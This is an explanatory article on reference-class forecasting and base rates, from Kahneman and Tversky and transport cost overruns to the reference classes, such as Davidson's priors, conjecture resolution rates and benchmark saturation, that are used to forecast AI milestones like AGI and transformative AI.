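# Reference-class forecasting of transformative AI milestones: base rates, resolution criteria and calibration

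## What is reference-class forecasting, and where has it been shown to work?

Reference-class forecasting is a way of predicting how something will turn out from how similar things turned out before. The forecaster picks a set of similar past cases, uses their outcomes as a starting estimate, and then adjusts for whatever is special about the present case. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky worked out the idea in the 1970s, and British transport planners made it an official procedure in 2004. Forecasters have since applied it to artificial intelligence, usually to predict when AI will reach some level of ability or have some effect on the economy.

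*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg 2006) retells a story from Kahneman's career that illustrates the method. Kahneman belonged to a team of academics and teachers who were writing a curriculum for a new high-school subject in Israel. Each member estimated how many months the job would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30. Someone then asked the team's expert on curriculum development to think of similar teams at a similar stage. He said that about 40 per cent of them had given up, and that he could not recall any that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He thought the present team was slightly below average compared with those teams. The team carried on and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

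The other curriculum teams are the reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the present one for their outcomes to inform a forecast. A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in the reference class, per case or per year, so the base rate of giving up was about 40 per cent. The team members took the inside view on their slips of paper, meaning that they forecast from the particulars of the case, such as its causes, plans and obstacles. The expert's recollections supplied the outside view, a forecast from the outcomes of similar cases. Although he already had the information for both views when he wrote his own estimate, it fell in the same range as everyone else's.

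The story is weak evidence. The reference class came from one man's memory, nobody counted the teams, and the story would probably not have become famous if it had ended the opposite way.

The AI forecasts discussed here concern milestones, which are defined events in AI capability, deployment or economic effect. Two common milestones are transformative AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI). Transformative AI is AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. AGI commonly means AI that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people, but Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) require only human-level performance at most economically valuable work in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. Such differences in definition can move a forecast date by decades.

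### Kahneman and Tversky's procedure

The curriculum team had an outside view but did not use it. In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977; usually cited in the 1979 version) proposed a rule for combining a record of similar cases with an expert's own guess. The rule was meant to correct predictions that are as extreme as the impressions behind them. For example, an editor reads a novel, feels that only one manuscript in twenty has impressed him more, and predicts sales in the top 5 per cent. But book sales are hard to predict, as he would admit, so his best guess ought to lie somewhere between the top 5 per cent and the average novel.

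The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a reference class whose outcomes the forecaster knows or can assess with reasonable confidence.
2. Estimate the distribution of outcomes in that class, above all its mean and its spread.
3. Make an intuitive estimate from what is known about the particular case.
4. Assess how predictable such cases are. The measure is r, the correlation between predictions and outcomes, which is 0 when predictions are worthless and 1 when they are perfect.
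5. Move the intuitive estimate towards the class mean, by an amount that depends on r.

The last step has a formula:

corrected estimate = class mean + r × (intuitive estimate − class mean)

Suppose projects in the class took ten years on average, the forecaster's intuitive estimate for this one is four years, and r is 0.3. The corrected estimate is 10 + 0.3 × (4 − 10), or 8.2 years. The forecaster should give the class mean if r is 0 and keep the intuitive estimate if r is 1.

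The corrected forecast therefore depends heavily on r, which the forecaster can calculate if there is a record of past predictions. If there is no record, Kahneman and Tversky suggest asking the expert how often he would correctly predict which of two cases will come out higher. If he answers with a proportion p, then 2p − 1 is a rough estimate of r. An editor who thinks he would rank 80 per cent of pairs of manuscripts correctly gets an r of 0.6. If he expects a book to sell 12,000 copies in a category that averages 4,000, his corrected forecast is 8,800. The r of 0.3 in the ten-year example corresponds to ranking 65 per cent of pairs correctly. Experts are likely to overestimate this proportion, because hindsight makes past outcomes look predictable and because they remember the times when a strong first impression proved right.

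The same correlation determines how wide the forecast's range should be. Under standard statistical assumptions, the range for a single case is the range for the class multiplied by √(1 − r²). If r is 0.3, what the forecaster knows about the particular case narrows the range by only 5 per cent. Most people find it hard to accept such a wide range. In the studies that Kahneman and Tversky cite, people gave ranges they were 98 per cent sure of, but the true value typically fell outside them more than a quarter of the time.

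The formula is hard to apply to the curriculum story because a mean needs a number from every case, and four teams in ten had no finishing date. Averaging only the teams that finished estimates how long the work takes if it is completed, but leaves out the chance that it never is. That is a large omission when forecasting a technology that may never arrive.

Kahneman and Tversky also raise the objection that a forecaster who follows their procedure will hardly ever predict something exceptional. They reply that a fallible forecaster can catch the few exceptional cases only by wrongly flagging many ordinary ones, which is usually a bad trade-off. That seems right for a publisher with hundreds of manuscripts, but less convincing for someone making a single forecast about an event that would be exceptional by definition.

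They also warned that nobody had systematically evaluated their procedure. They offered it as a suggestion for better practice.

### Cost overruns and the Edinburgh tram

The largest body of evidence comes from transport. Flyvbjerg and his collaborators compared the final costs of roads, railways, and bridges and tunnels with the forecasts. All three groups cost more than forecast on average, and passenger numbers on new railways were 51.4 per cent below forecast. Cost forecasts did not improve over the 70 years the data cover.

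Flyvbjerg argues from this pattern that bad data and bad models cannot be the main cause, because honest technical errors would fall on both sides of zero and should shrink as methods improve. He blames optimism, which is self-deception, and "strategic misrepresentation", where planners misstate the numbers to get a project approved. An outside view avoids both by ignoring the planners' reasoning and looking at what past projects cost. It still requires someone who wants an accurate forecast, and a city competing for national funds may not want one.

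In 2003 the British Treasury instructed appraisers to use data from past projects to correct for optimism. The Department for Transport then hired Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi to produce the corrections, and from August 2004 local authorities had to use them when they applied for funding. Each correction is an uplift, a percentage that the planner adds to the estimated cost. Its size depends on how much risk of an overrun the funder will accept.

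| Type of project | Average cost overrun | Uplift for a 50% chance of staying within budget | Uplift for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 20.4% | 15% | 32% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33.8% | 23% | 55% |
| Rail | 44.7% | 40% | 57% |

A road with an estimated cost of £100 million therefore gets a budget of £115 million if the funder accepts a 50 per cent chance of an overrun, and £132 million if the funder accepts only a 20 per cent chance. The road figures are based on 172 completed projects and the rail figures on 46.

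The first recorded use of reference-class forecasting was in October 2004, for Line 2 of a planned tram in Edinburgh. The promoter had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added £64 million for contingency and optimism, about £320 million in all. The consultants Ove Arup, who reviewed the case for the Scottish Parliament, applied the rail uplifts to the base cost. They calculated that the project would have a 50 per cent chance of staying within a budget of £357 million and an 80 per cent chance of staying within £400 million. They thought even these figures were low, because the uplifts suit projects about to be approved and Line 2 was at a much earlier stage. According to *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), the forecast led to a re-evaluation of the tram.

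The 2004 estimate covered only Line 2 of the Edinburgh tram, so it isn't comparable with the final cost of £776 million, which was for a different scheme. The fair comparison starts from the final business case of December 2007, which priced a route from the airport to Newhaven at £498.1 million and promised an opening in early 2011. According to Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018), in *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, the tram opened three years late, in May 2014, and ran 52 per cent over budget after inflation, even though the city had cut the route short of Newhaven.

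The 2007 budget included a 15 per cent allowance for risk, which the project team believed would cover costs with 90 per cent certainty. Based on the British rail data, that level of certainty required an allowance of about 70 per cent. The actual overrun was 52 per cent, which falls between the allowances that would have given a 50 per cent and an 80 per cent chance of staying within budget. Edinburgh was therefore somewhat worse than the average rail project. One project cannot confirm a distribution, but the team's analysis had implied that an overrun this large was very unlikely.

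The tram team had the official guidance and had looked at other projects. In a 2005 draft, it argued that the tram was "standard" civil engineering, a category whose data came from three road schemes. It then cut the recommended uplift from 44 to 24 per cent, citing its progress in managing 237 identified risks. By the final business case, it had dropped the separate allowance for optimism, and it pointed to seven light-rail schemes, none of which had overrun by more than 25 per cent. Each of these choices made the forecast more optimistic. Flyvbjerg allows managers to use a lower uplift only if they have evidence that they estimate costs significantly better than their predecessors did, and an untried contracting strategy does not qualify.

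The transport research leaves little doubt that planners who rely on the inside view err in a consistent direction. Testing whether budgets with uplifts are accurate would require the final costs of a set of projects that used uplifts from the start. Flyvbjerg and Budzier do compare the rail class of 2004 with a larger one from 2016. In the newer data, the 40th percentile of overruns was lower and the 80th was higher. A funder who used the 2004 uplift for the 80th percentile would therefore have overrun more than one time in five, either because railways had changed or because the original 46 projects were too few to estimate the upper end reliably. Flyvbjerg helped produce nearly all of this evidence, since he built the uplifts and was lead author of the report to the inquiry. Governments have still found it persuasive, and *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) lists London's £16 billion Crossrail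 among the later projects that used the method.

### Experiments with forecasters

A few controlled comparisons offer more convincing evidence than overrun statistics. In a small one that Flyvbjerg reports, new college students expected, on average, to do better than 84 per cent of the others in their subject. Both they and a second group knew their own entrance scores and those of their peers, but the second group had to state them before predicting. The second group's predictions were 20 per cent lower, which was still too high.

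*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports a much larger test. The US intelligence community sponsored four years of forecasting tournaments in which university-based teams gave daily probabilities for political and economic events. One team, the Good Judgment Project, used the tournaments to test a training module that took less than an hour. The first item on the module's ten-point checklist was to find a comparison class, another name for a reference class, and estimate its base rate. Across all four years, trained forecasters had Brier scores 6 to 11 per cent better than those of the control group. The Brier score measures the squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes.

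That is a good result for an hour of training, and forecasting experiments seldom run for so long on real events. But the training also taught people to average several estimates and to watch for overconfidence, so the gain can only be credited to the module as a whole. Chang and colleagues call for research to isolate which parts helped, and on which kinds of problem. Their experiment is good evidence for training in which base rates come first, but weaker evidence for base rates alone.

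Many forecasting questions have no ready statistics, only a few somewhat similar past cases. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested a method for such questions. They asked experts to list as many analogies to a case as they could, rate how similar each one was, and match its outcome to one of the case's possible outcomes. An administrator then derived the forecast from these answers, so the experts could not argue for an outcome they favoured. The method was tested on eight conflicts, where the task was to predict what the parties would decide.

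Experts who forecast without structured analogies were right 32 per cent of the time, little better than chance, while those who used them were right 46 per cent of the time. Among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one, 60 per cent of forecasts were right. Letting the experts collaborate did not make their forecasts more accurate.

The increase from 32 to 46 per cent is more trustworthy than the 60 per cent figure, which comes from a self-selected group. Experts who have lived through a close parallel may know more, or may have happened to get a familiar kind of conflict. Eight situations are also a small sample, and at 46 per cent accuracy the method was still wrong more than half the time.

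### What the successes had in common

The transport forecasts could draw on dozens of completed rail projects and more road projects. They also had a common measure, percentage overrun, which made it possible to compare projects as different as a tunnel and a tramline. Kahneman and Tversky recommend this approach when the cost of a new product seems incomparable with anything else. They suggest asking by how much the product will exceed its budget, which gives the forecaster a reference class to use.

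Reference-class forecasting also works better when the pattern of errors is stable. Planners kept making the same error for seventy years, so old projects remain informative about new ones. Kahneman and Tversky reached the same conclusion when they looked for experts who were not overconfident. Their example was weather forecasters, who see similar patterns repeatedly and learn the next day how each one ended. The conflicts that Green and Armstrong studied met these conditions least well, because forecasters had a few remembered episodes instead of a data set. The method improved forecasts of those conflicts but did not make them good.

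AI milestones differ widely in how many completed cases they give a forecaster to count. Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, are the easiest to forecast this way because there are many of them, they yield scores, and leading ones often reach their ceiling within two years of release, as Sarma and colleagues note. Transformative AI is the hardest. Its definition names two precedents, the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and neither involved AI. AGI has no completed case. In a review largely drafted by language models and checked by researchers, Sarma and colleagues conclude that historical analogies are of limited value here. They add that the field has too few resolved forecasts to tell whether its methods are any good.

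AI milestones also lack a common measure. Everybody can agree on what a tram cost, but two people may watch the same AI system at work and disagree about whether AGI has arrived. The pace of AI research has been uneven too, so a rate from one period may be of little use for predicting the next. Progress slowed during the AI "winters", and the present boom rests on investment without precedent in the field. AI systems also now help with AI research itself, which could change the pace again.

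Flyvbjerg would object that people most need the outside view for unfamiliar ventures, because they are most optimistic about them. He has a point, but the ventures he has in mind are new to a particular town and use well-known technology. He concedes that the right class is harder to choose for new and unfamiliar technologies. Kahneman and Tversky went further and called some problems "essentially unique", with little or no record to consult. One of their examples was the date of an effective cure for leukaemia, and a date for AGI is much the same kind of question.

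They still saw a way to approach some of these questions. For example, a forecaster asked to predict England's share of the world market for personalised urban transport in the year 2000 could start from the country's share across many advanced technologies, then consider how transport was likely to compare. Forecasters can do the same for AI by asking how long ambitious research goals have usually taken, or how often a new technology has changed an economy's growth. Such questions have past cases to count, though these cases resemble AI much less closely than one railway resembles another.

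## Which reference classes have been used for AI milestones?

To estimate how long ambitious research goals have usually taken, forecasters must decide which goals to count. They have tried at least half a dozen reference classes for AI, from unproved mathematical conjectures to past changes in the growth of the world economy. The yearly rates these classes imply range from a small fraction of one per cent to about 30 per cent, partly because the classes really differ and partly because of how people compiled the lists.

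### How to build a class

A forecaster should write down the rule for which cases belong in a reference class before looking at how those cases turned out. "Technologies that a funded research field set out to build between 1900 and 1980" is a usable rule, because two people applying it separately would produce similar lists. A rule such as "great technological breakthroughs" would include only technologies that succeeded, so it isn't usable.

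Each member of a reference class also needs a start date. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, starts counting for AGI in 1956, when a meeting at Dartmouth launched AI as a field, and includes only years of sustained research. Davidson's reviewers suggested other classes, including the time from a technology's inception to its realisation, which for flight would run from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers. For most of that period nobody did anything like aeronautical research, so a rate calculated over all of it would have made flight look very unlikely in 1900.

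The rate is the number of successes divided by the total years of effort across all members of the class, achieved or not. Suppose ten technologies satisfy the rule. Researchers achieved four, after 20, 25, 35 and 40 years, for a total of 120 years of effort. They have spent a combined 380 years on the other six without success. The class therefore has 4 successes in 500 technology-years, or 0.8 per cent a year. If the forecaster drops the six unachieved technologies, the rate rises to 4 in 120, or 3.3 per cent a year. Over thirty years, the lower rate gives a 21 per cent chance of success and the higher rate gives 64 per cent.

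Dropping the six is an example of survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by only the members that passed some selection. It is easy to commit because failures leave few records. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), for example, the mathematician Terence Tao describes AI's results as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". Calculating AI's success rate requires the number of problems it attempted as well as the number it solved.

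Unfinished cases need the same care. Researchers may yet achieve some of the six technologies, so it is fair to count only the years so far and wrong to treat these cases as permanent failures. If researchers abandon a field, the count ends on the day work stops.

### Technologies that researchers set out to build

Davidson considers the most informative class to be ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to develop. He lists eleven examples, with a median completion time of 75 years. AGI belongs in this class because experts regard it as feasible in principle and well-funded organisations are trying to build it. His definition of AGI also requires the programs to do the work for no more than a human would cost.

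He expresses each estimate as a first-trial probability, which is the chance of success on the first unit of effort (here, one year of research) before anyone has observed a failure.

| Davidson's estimate for this class | First-trial probability | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 1 in 50 | 50% chance of success within 50 years |
| Conservative | 1 in 300 | 25% chance within 100 years |
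| Lower bound | 1 in 3,000 | 3% chance within 100 years |

The list's weakness is that all eleven examples succeeded. If they were the whole class, half would have arrived by year 75, which implies a constant rate of about 0.9 per cent a year. Davidson says he tried to allow for this selection in his conservative estimate, which is roughly a third of that rate. The size of the allowance is a judgement because it cannot be calculated from a list without failures. In the hypothetical class above, including the unachieved technologies cut the rate to a quarter, and the cut could be larger for real research fields.

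The membership rule is loose too. Davidson admits that words such as "ambitious" and "serious" are vague, and a small change in wording can greatly change what the class includes. One reviewer proposed a class of "crazy-hard ancient ambitions" instead, which included immortality, teleportation, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the moon. People have achieved the last of these. But alchemists had no modern research field behind them, which is a good reason to prefer Davidson's class.

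Davidson also checked whether his method gives probabilities that are too high. If it gave a high probability to every technology that researchers are working on, it would predict implausibly many inventions. He supposes that scientific fields were trying to build ten transformative technologies in 2020, and that fewer than 0.5 of them, on average, would arrive within ten years. This caps the first-trial probability at about 1 in 100. If he expects fewer than 0.25 to arrive, the cap is 1 in 300. The check is sensible, but its inputs are guesses about the future rather than historical data, and Davidson gives very little weight to the exact numbers.

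### Technologies that transformed work and society

Another of Davidson's classes selects technologies by their effect. AGI might transform work and society, so he asks how often any technology has done so. He assumes two such events. The natural candidates are the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

Two events in about 10,000 years would be a rate of 0.02 per cent a year. Davidson argues that a calendar year is the wrong unit over such a span because technology advances much faster now than in ancient times. He therefore makes the chance of a transformative development in any year proportional to that year's technological progress. On that basis, the first-trial probability for AGI should be below 1 in 130, or 0.8 per cent. The figure is an upper bound because AGI is only one of the transformative technologies that could arrive.

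The bound is nearly forty times the plain count, so most of it comes from the weighting rather than the two events. Davidson adds that there may be no past developments with an impact comparable to AGI's. He still finds the class somewhat informative because people often object that AGI would change too much to be realistic, and a class defined by impact quantifies that objection.

### Mathematical conjectures

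Conjectures have much better data. A conjecture is a mathematical statement that somebody has proposed but nobody has yet proved or disproved, so researchers can record when it was proposed and, if mathematicians settle it, when that happened. AI Impacts, a research group that gathers evidence about the future of AI, collected the conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014 and updated their status in 2020. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal explains that the group used a Kaplan-Meier estimator, a method from medical statistics that accounts for unfinished cases. For each age, it calculates the share of conjectures still open at that age that mathematicians then solved. A conjecture from 1950 that was still unsolved in 2020 counts as open for its first 70 years and then leaves the calculation.

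The results fit a curve with a half-life of 117 years, meaning that half of the conjectures were still open 117 years after being posed, a quarter after 234 years, and so on. On this curve, about 0.6 per cent of open conjectures are resolved each year, or 1 in 170, the figure Davidson uses.

Using Wikipedia still introduces survivorship bias. Bergal thinks old conjectures are more likely to be remembered if someone solved them, which would make the estimated rate of solution too high. Very hard conjectures may also be more famous, which would make the estimate too low, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

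Davidson says this class has the best data of his four but is the least informative, because proving a conjecture has little in common with building AGI. The pace of proof has also begun to change. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had made ten mathematical advances, including solutions to three problems posed by Paul Erdős (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Many mathematicians described such results as a phase transition in what AI can do. The 117-year half-life comes from a period when people did the proofs, so it is a poor guide to the next decade of mathematics. Using it to forecast AI has also become somewhat circular, because AI is now one of the influences on how quickly conjectures are proved.

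Davidson combined his four classes by judgement. He settled on a first-trial probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central figure. He thought others could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more. He chose these classes because he could get a number from each, and did not claim they were the most relevant.

### Abrupt jumps in technology

A forecaster who extends a trend in AI performance also needs to know how often such trends break. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures a jump by how many years early the progress came. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new invention takes it to 800, that is 100 years of progress in five years, a jump of 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump large if it is worth at least 100 years, and robust if the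 earlier trend was clear enough to make the break unmistakable.

The group examined 38 trends and found that ten events, each described in Grace (2020), had produced large, robust jumps in 12 of them. The atomic bomb produced the biggest jump. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half the strength of TNT to twice its strength, weight for weight, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. The two AI trends studied were smoother. AlexNet, a 2012 neural network for image recognition, was only a few years ahead of a short trend, and ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018 never jumped by as much as ten years of progress at the earlier rate.

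On average, a trend had a large robust jump in 0.1 per cent of its years. This is a loose upper bound for technology in general, because AI Impacts (2019) went looking for jumps. It gathered around ninety suggestions of changes that might have been abrupt, many from questions posted on Facebook and Quora. People answering such a question think of the atomic bomb, not the many technologies that improved a little every year. Pooling the years from all the trends gives a lower rate of about 0.02 per cent, though that figure depends heavily on metrics that begin with thousands of years of poor data.

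Whether something counts as a jump also depends on the curve fitted to the earlier data. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of 1858, was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if they had been growing hyperbolically. The choice of measure matters too. Aeroplanes improved gradually from 1903, but none could cross the Atlantic nonstop until 1919, and the first to do so was about four times as fast as the best liner. A milestone defined by a threshold can therefore arrive suddenly even if the underlying technology improves steadily.

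This class provides evidence about whether progress will be sudden, but little about when a milestone will be reached, which is what most milestone forecasts predict. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* considers the default chance of a large jump quite low. It finds the arguments for treating AGI as an exception uncompelling, "but not decisively so".

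### Accelerations of the world economy

Forecasts of economic effects can draw on economic history, where the growth of world output has sped up at least twice. The economist Robin Hanson modelled this history as a sequence of growth modes, each with its own steady doubling time. The version that he preferred in Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, has three:

| Mode | Time for world output to double | Doublings attributed to the mode |
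|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | more than 9.2 so far |

The industrial figure is the model's prediction of where growth would settle, but output was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. He attributed the difference to a slow transition that was still under way.

Each new growth mode was more than a hundred times faster than the one before. Hanson calculated that if another followed the same pattern, the economy would double roughly every two weeks. He also estimated when it might begin by assuming that the industrial mode would last for as many doublings as one of its predecessors. His preferred model gave 1976 and 1996, both already past. A simpler model with four modes gave dates from 1963 to 2162. Two transitions can support about as much as Hanson concluded by December 2000, that the record "weakly suggests"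 a new mode within the next century.

Hanson does not calculate a yearly rate, but a rough one can be worked out from his figures. Hunting and farming together lasted 16.5 doublings and ended in two transitions, or about one every eight doublings. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019 (Roodman 2020, *Modeling the Human Trajectory*). At that pace, one transition every eight doublings is a rate of about 0.6 per cent a year. This leaves out the industrial mode, which should be counted as an unfinished case because it has not ended. Including its 9.2 doublings lowers the rate to about 0.4 per cent.

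Roodman reads the same history as one continuous acceleration. He fitted a model with random shocks to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In the fitted model, a larger economy tends to grow faster, and output eventually becomes infinite, which is impossible. The median year for that is 2047, give or take 16 years. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* gives a more usable version of the result, a 50 per cent chance that the economy will be growing by at least 30 per cent a year by 2043.

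The model fits most of the record well, but it underestimates growth in the nineteenth century and overestimates it since 1990. The second error is more worrying for a forecast because it affects the most recent years. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and projected, apparently as a joke, that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The population growth rate instead peaked in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

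Whether economic growth came in separate modes or accelerated continuously matters because, as *A note on historical economic growth* points out, separate modes raise the question of whether a still faster one might follow. The data can't settle which happened, because most people lived near subsistence before 1800, so estimates of early output are mostly estimates of population. Roodman's series, for example, begins with 4 million people producing 400 dollars each.

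Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, notes that output per person in the most advanced economies has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, with no sign of speeding up. Extending that trend gives 2 per cent annual growth per person until 2100. Over the longer record, growth in world output has accelerated, first passing 0.03 per cent a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3 per cent in 1400 and 3 per cent shortly after 1900. Extending that sequence gives 30 per cent a year within decades. On these two trends alone, Davidson would neither rule out explosive growth this century nor confidently expect it. He gives the recent trend more weight for the near future because its data are better, and the long trend more weight further out.

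### The spread of electricity

Electricity is the usual example of a general-purpose technology, one that finds uses in almost every part of the economy, as steam power and computers also did. This reference class is used to estimate how long a working invention takes to come into wide use, rather than the chance of a discovery in a given year. Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors did not supply half of the power in American factories until about 1920. Factory owners had built their plants around a single steam engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts, and they gained little from electricity until they rearranged the work.

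A forecaster could use such delays to estimate how long firms will take to adopt AI once it can do a job. However, the class has few members, and the length of each delay depends on the chosen start date and adoption threshold. AI may also spread faster than electricity because it reaches customers over existing networks, but firms will still have to reorganise to make full use of it, as factories slowly did with electricity.

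Electrification and computing both spread during the 150 years in which output per person at the frontier grew by a steady 2 per cent a year. A technology can therefore spread through the whole economy without speeding up its growth. Forecasters need to distinguish wide deployment from transformative effect, even when the same technology might achieve both.

### Benchmarks

The class with the most recent members consists of AI benchmarks that were hard at launch. A forecaster can define it as tests on which the best model scored below, say, 10 per cent at release, and count a success when a model passes 90 per cent. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) gives its first and latest scores. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles, all of which people can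 solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports its scores in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

| Benchmark | Launch | Best score at launch | Latest best score | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | about 5% | 97.6% (September 2026) | 14 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% | 62.7% (September 2026) | under 6 months |

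Epoch corrected the FrontierMath problem set between the two scores. The model that scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with the foundation's standard test software scored 99.9 per cent with software that included features designed by OpenAI. Under the 90 per cent rule, FrontierMath Tier 4 is a success, and ARC-AGI-3 is either a success or an unfinished case, depending on which software the forecaster accepts.

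Two benchmarks are too few to estimate a rate. A proper count would need the same entries for ARC-AGI-2 and Humanity's Last Exam, both released in early 2025, and for tests that never became well known. Sarma and colleagues report a two-year lifetime for many leading benchmarks. If half of them saturate, or reach their ceiling, in that time, the rate is roughly 29 per cent a year. But leading benchmarks are a selected group, because developers work hardest on the tests that get the most attention, and a benchmark that nobody tries to beat can stay unbeaten for years without anyone noticing.

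The lifetimes of past benchmarks are good evidence about how long the next one will last. A forecaster should expect models to take a year or two to pass 90 per cent on a new and difficult test, and would need a specific reason to say ten. These lifetimes are also a reason not to call a task out of reach just because current models fail at it.

Benchmark results are much weaker evidence about transformative AI. A benchmark needs questions that a program can grade, which excludes most of what makes a job difficult, such as working out what a client wants. Sarma and colleagues also report that test questions from widely used benchmarks have leaked into training data, so a high score can overstate ability. Models have now saturated many benchmarks without the economy changing on anything like the scale of the Industrial Revolution, so saturation alone does not show that AI is transformative.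 The ARC Prize Foundation made the same distinction when it said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

### Which class suits which milestone

Sarma and colleagues separate technical capability, deployment and the transformation of society, three stages that forecasts often treat as one. The reference classes used for AI milestones divide in much the same way.

| Class | Rough yearly rate | Milestone it suits |
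|---|---|---|
| Hard benchmarks | about 29%, if half saturate within two years | Capability: a score on a new test |
| Mathematical conjectures | 0.6% | Capability: one well-defined research problem |
| Ambitious technologies | 0.3% (Davidson's conservative estimate) | Capability: AGI |
| Abrupt jumps | at most about 0.1% per trend | Capability: a sudden break in a trend |
| General-purpose technologies | none; a delay, about four decades for electricity | Deployment: the share of firms or work that uses AI |
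| Transformative technologies | below 0.8% | Economic effect: a change in work and society |
| Growth accelerations | 0.4% to 0.6% | Economic effect: faster growth of world output |

A forecast can be badly wrong if its reference class doesn't fit the milestone. An event with a 29 per cent chance of happening each year has a 97 per cent chance of happening within ten years, while an event with a 0.3 per cent annual chance has only a 3 per cent chance. Both rates come from defensible readings of the past, but a forecaster who uses the 29 per cent benchmark rate for AGI is treating AGI as another benchmark.

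Milestones further down the table also depend on those above them. AI can't transform the economy until firms deploy it, and they can't deploy it until it works, so a forecast for transformative AI that considers only capability will usually be too early. Experts seem to allow for this delay. In the large survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years, which is longer than the factories took to electrify.

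## How does a base rate become a probability for a given year?

Most of the base rates for AI milestones are chances per year, but forecasters need the chance by a date. Statisticians call the chance that an event happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet, the hazard rate, h. If the yearly hazard rate is known and constant, the probability of at least one success in m years is 1 − (1 − h)^m, so a yearly chance of 1 in 300 becomes 5.2 per cent over 16 years.

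Nobody knows the hazard rate for AGI. The reference classes in Davidson's report support probabilities from 1 in 50 to 1 in 3,000 for the first year of effort, and each year without AGI is some evidence that the true rate is low. A forecaster therefore needs a rule for choosing an initial estimate and lowering it as those years accumulate.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The best-known rule comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. He asked how confident we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that each day has the same unknown chance of a sunrise, and that every value of that chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the outset. After S successes in N trials, the probability that the next trial succeeds is then

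(S + 1) / (N + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the probability of success on the next trial as the fraction of successes we would have if we had already seen two extra trials, one success and one failure. Without these "virtual observations", the estimated probability of a fourth sunrise after three in a row would be 100%, and the estimate for AGI would be 0% because it has never happened.

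Davidson first applies the rule to AGI as it stands. Counting each year since 1956 as a trial gives 64 failures by 2020, so the chance of failure in the next year is 65/66. If that year fails too, the chance of failure in the year after is 66/67, and so on. The chance that all 16 years to 2036 fail is

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81

because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. That is about 80 per cent, which leaves a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2036.

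He rejects this figure because the same rule, applied in 1956, would have given the field's founders a 50 per cent chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91 per cent chance within ten. Ambitious research almost never succeeds that fast, and people could have known this in 1956. Because the rule's starting probability is far too high, its estimate is still too high after 64 failures.

The early predictions also depend on an arbitrary choice of unit. If a trial lasts two years instead of one, the chance of AGI within the first ten years drops to 83 per cent, and if it lasts a month, the chance rises to 99 per cent. (The forecast for 2036 barely moves, because by 2020 there have been plenty of trials on any of these definitions.)

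Laplace's starting assumption is questionable outside AI as well. *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* points out that it makes a chance between 0 and 0.0001 as plausible as one between 0.3456 and 0.3457. But many real processes rarely succeed, so very small chances should get extra weight.

### Four inputs and a formula

Davidson keeps Laplace's method but changes its inputs. He calls the result a semi-informative prior, a probability distribution over when AGI will arrive, based on broad reference classes, research inputs and the fact that AGI has not happened yet. The prior has four inputs.

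| Input | What it controls | In the Laplace calculation | Davidson's preferred values |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability | The chance of success on the first trial | 1/2 | 1/300, within a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100 |
| Virtual successes | How slowly failures change the estimate | 1 | 0.5 to 1, usually 1 |
| Start date | When failures begin to count | 1956 | Mostly 1956 |
| Definition of a trial | The unit of effort | A year | A year, 1% more research or 1% more computing power |

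With one virtual success the arithmetic stays simple. Let f be the first-trial probability. If f is 1/300, the forecaster starts with one imaginary success and 299 imaginary failures, or 1/f − 1 failures in general. After n real failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

1 / (1/f + n)

This hazard rate starts at f and declines, because the forecaster doesn't know the true chance of success and a long run of failures makes low values more likely. The model assumes that the true chance itself is the same on every trial.

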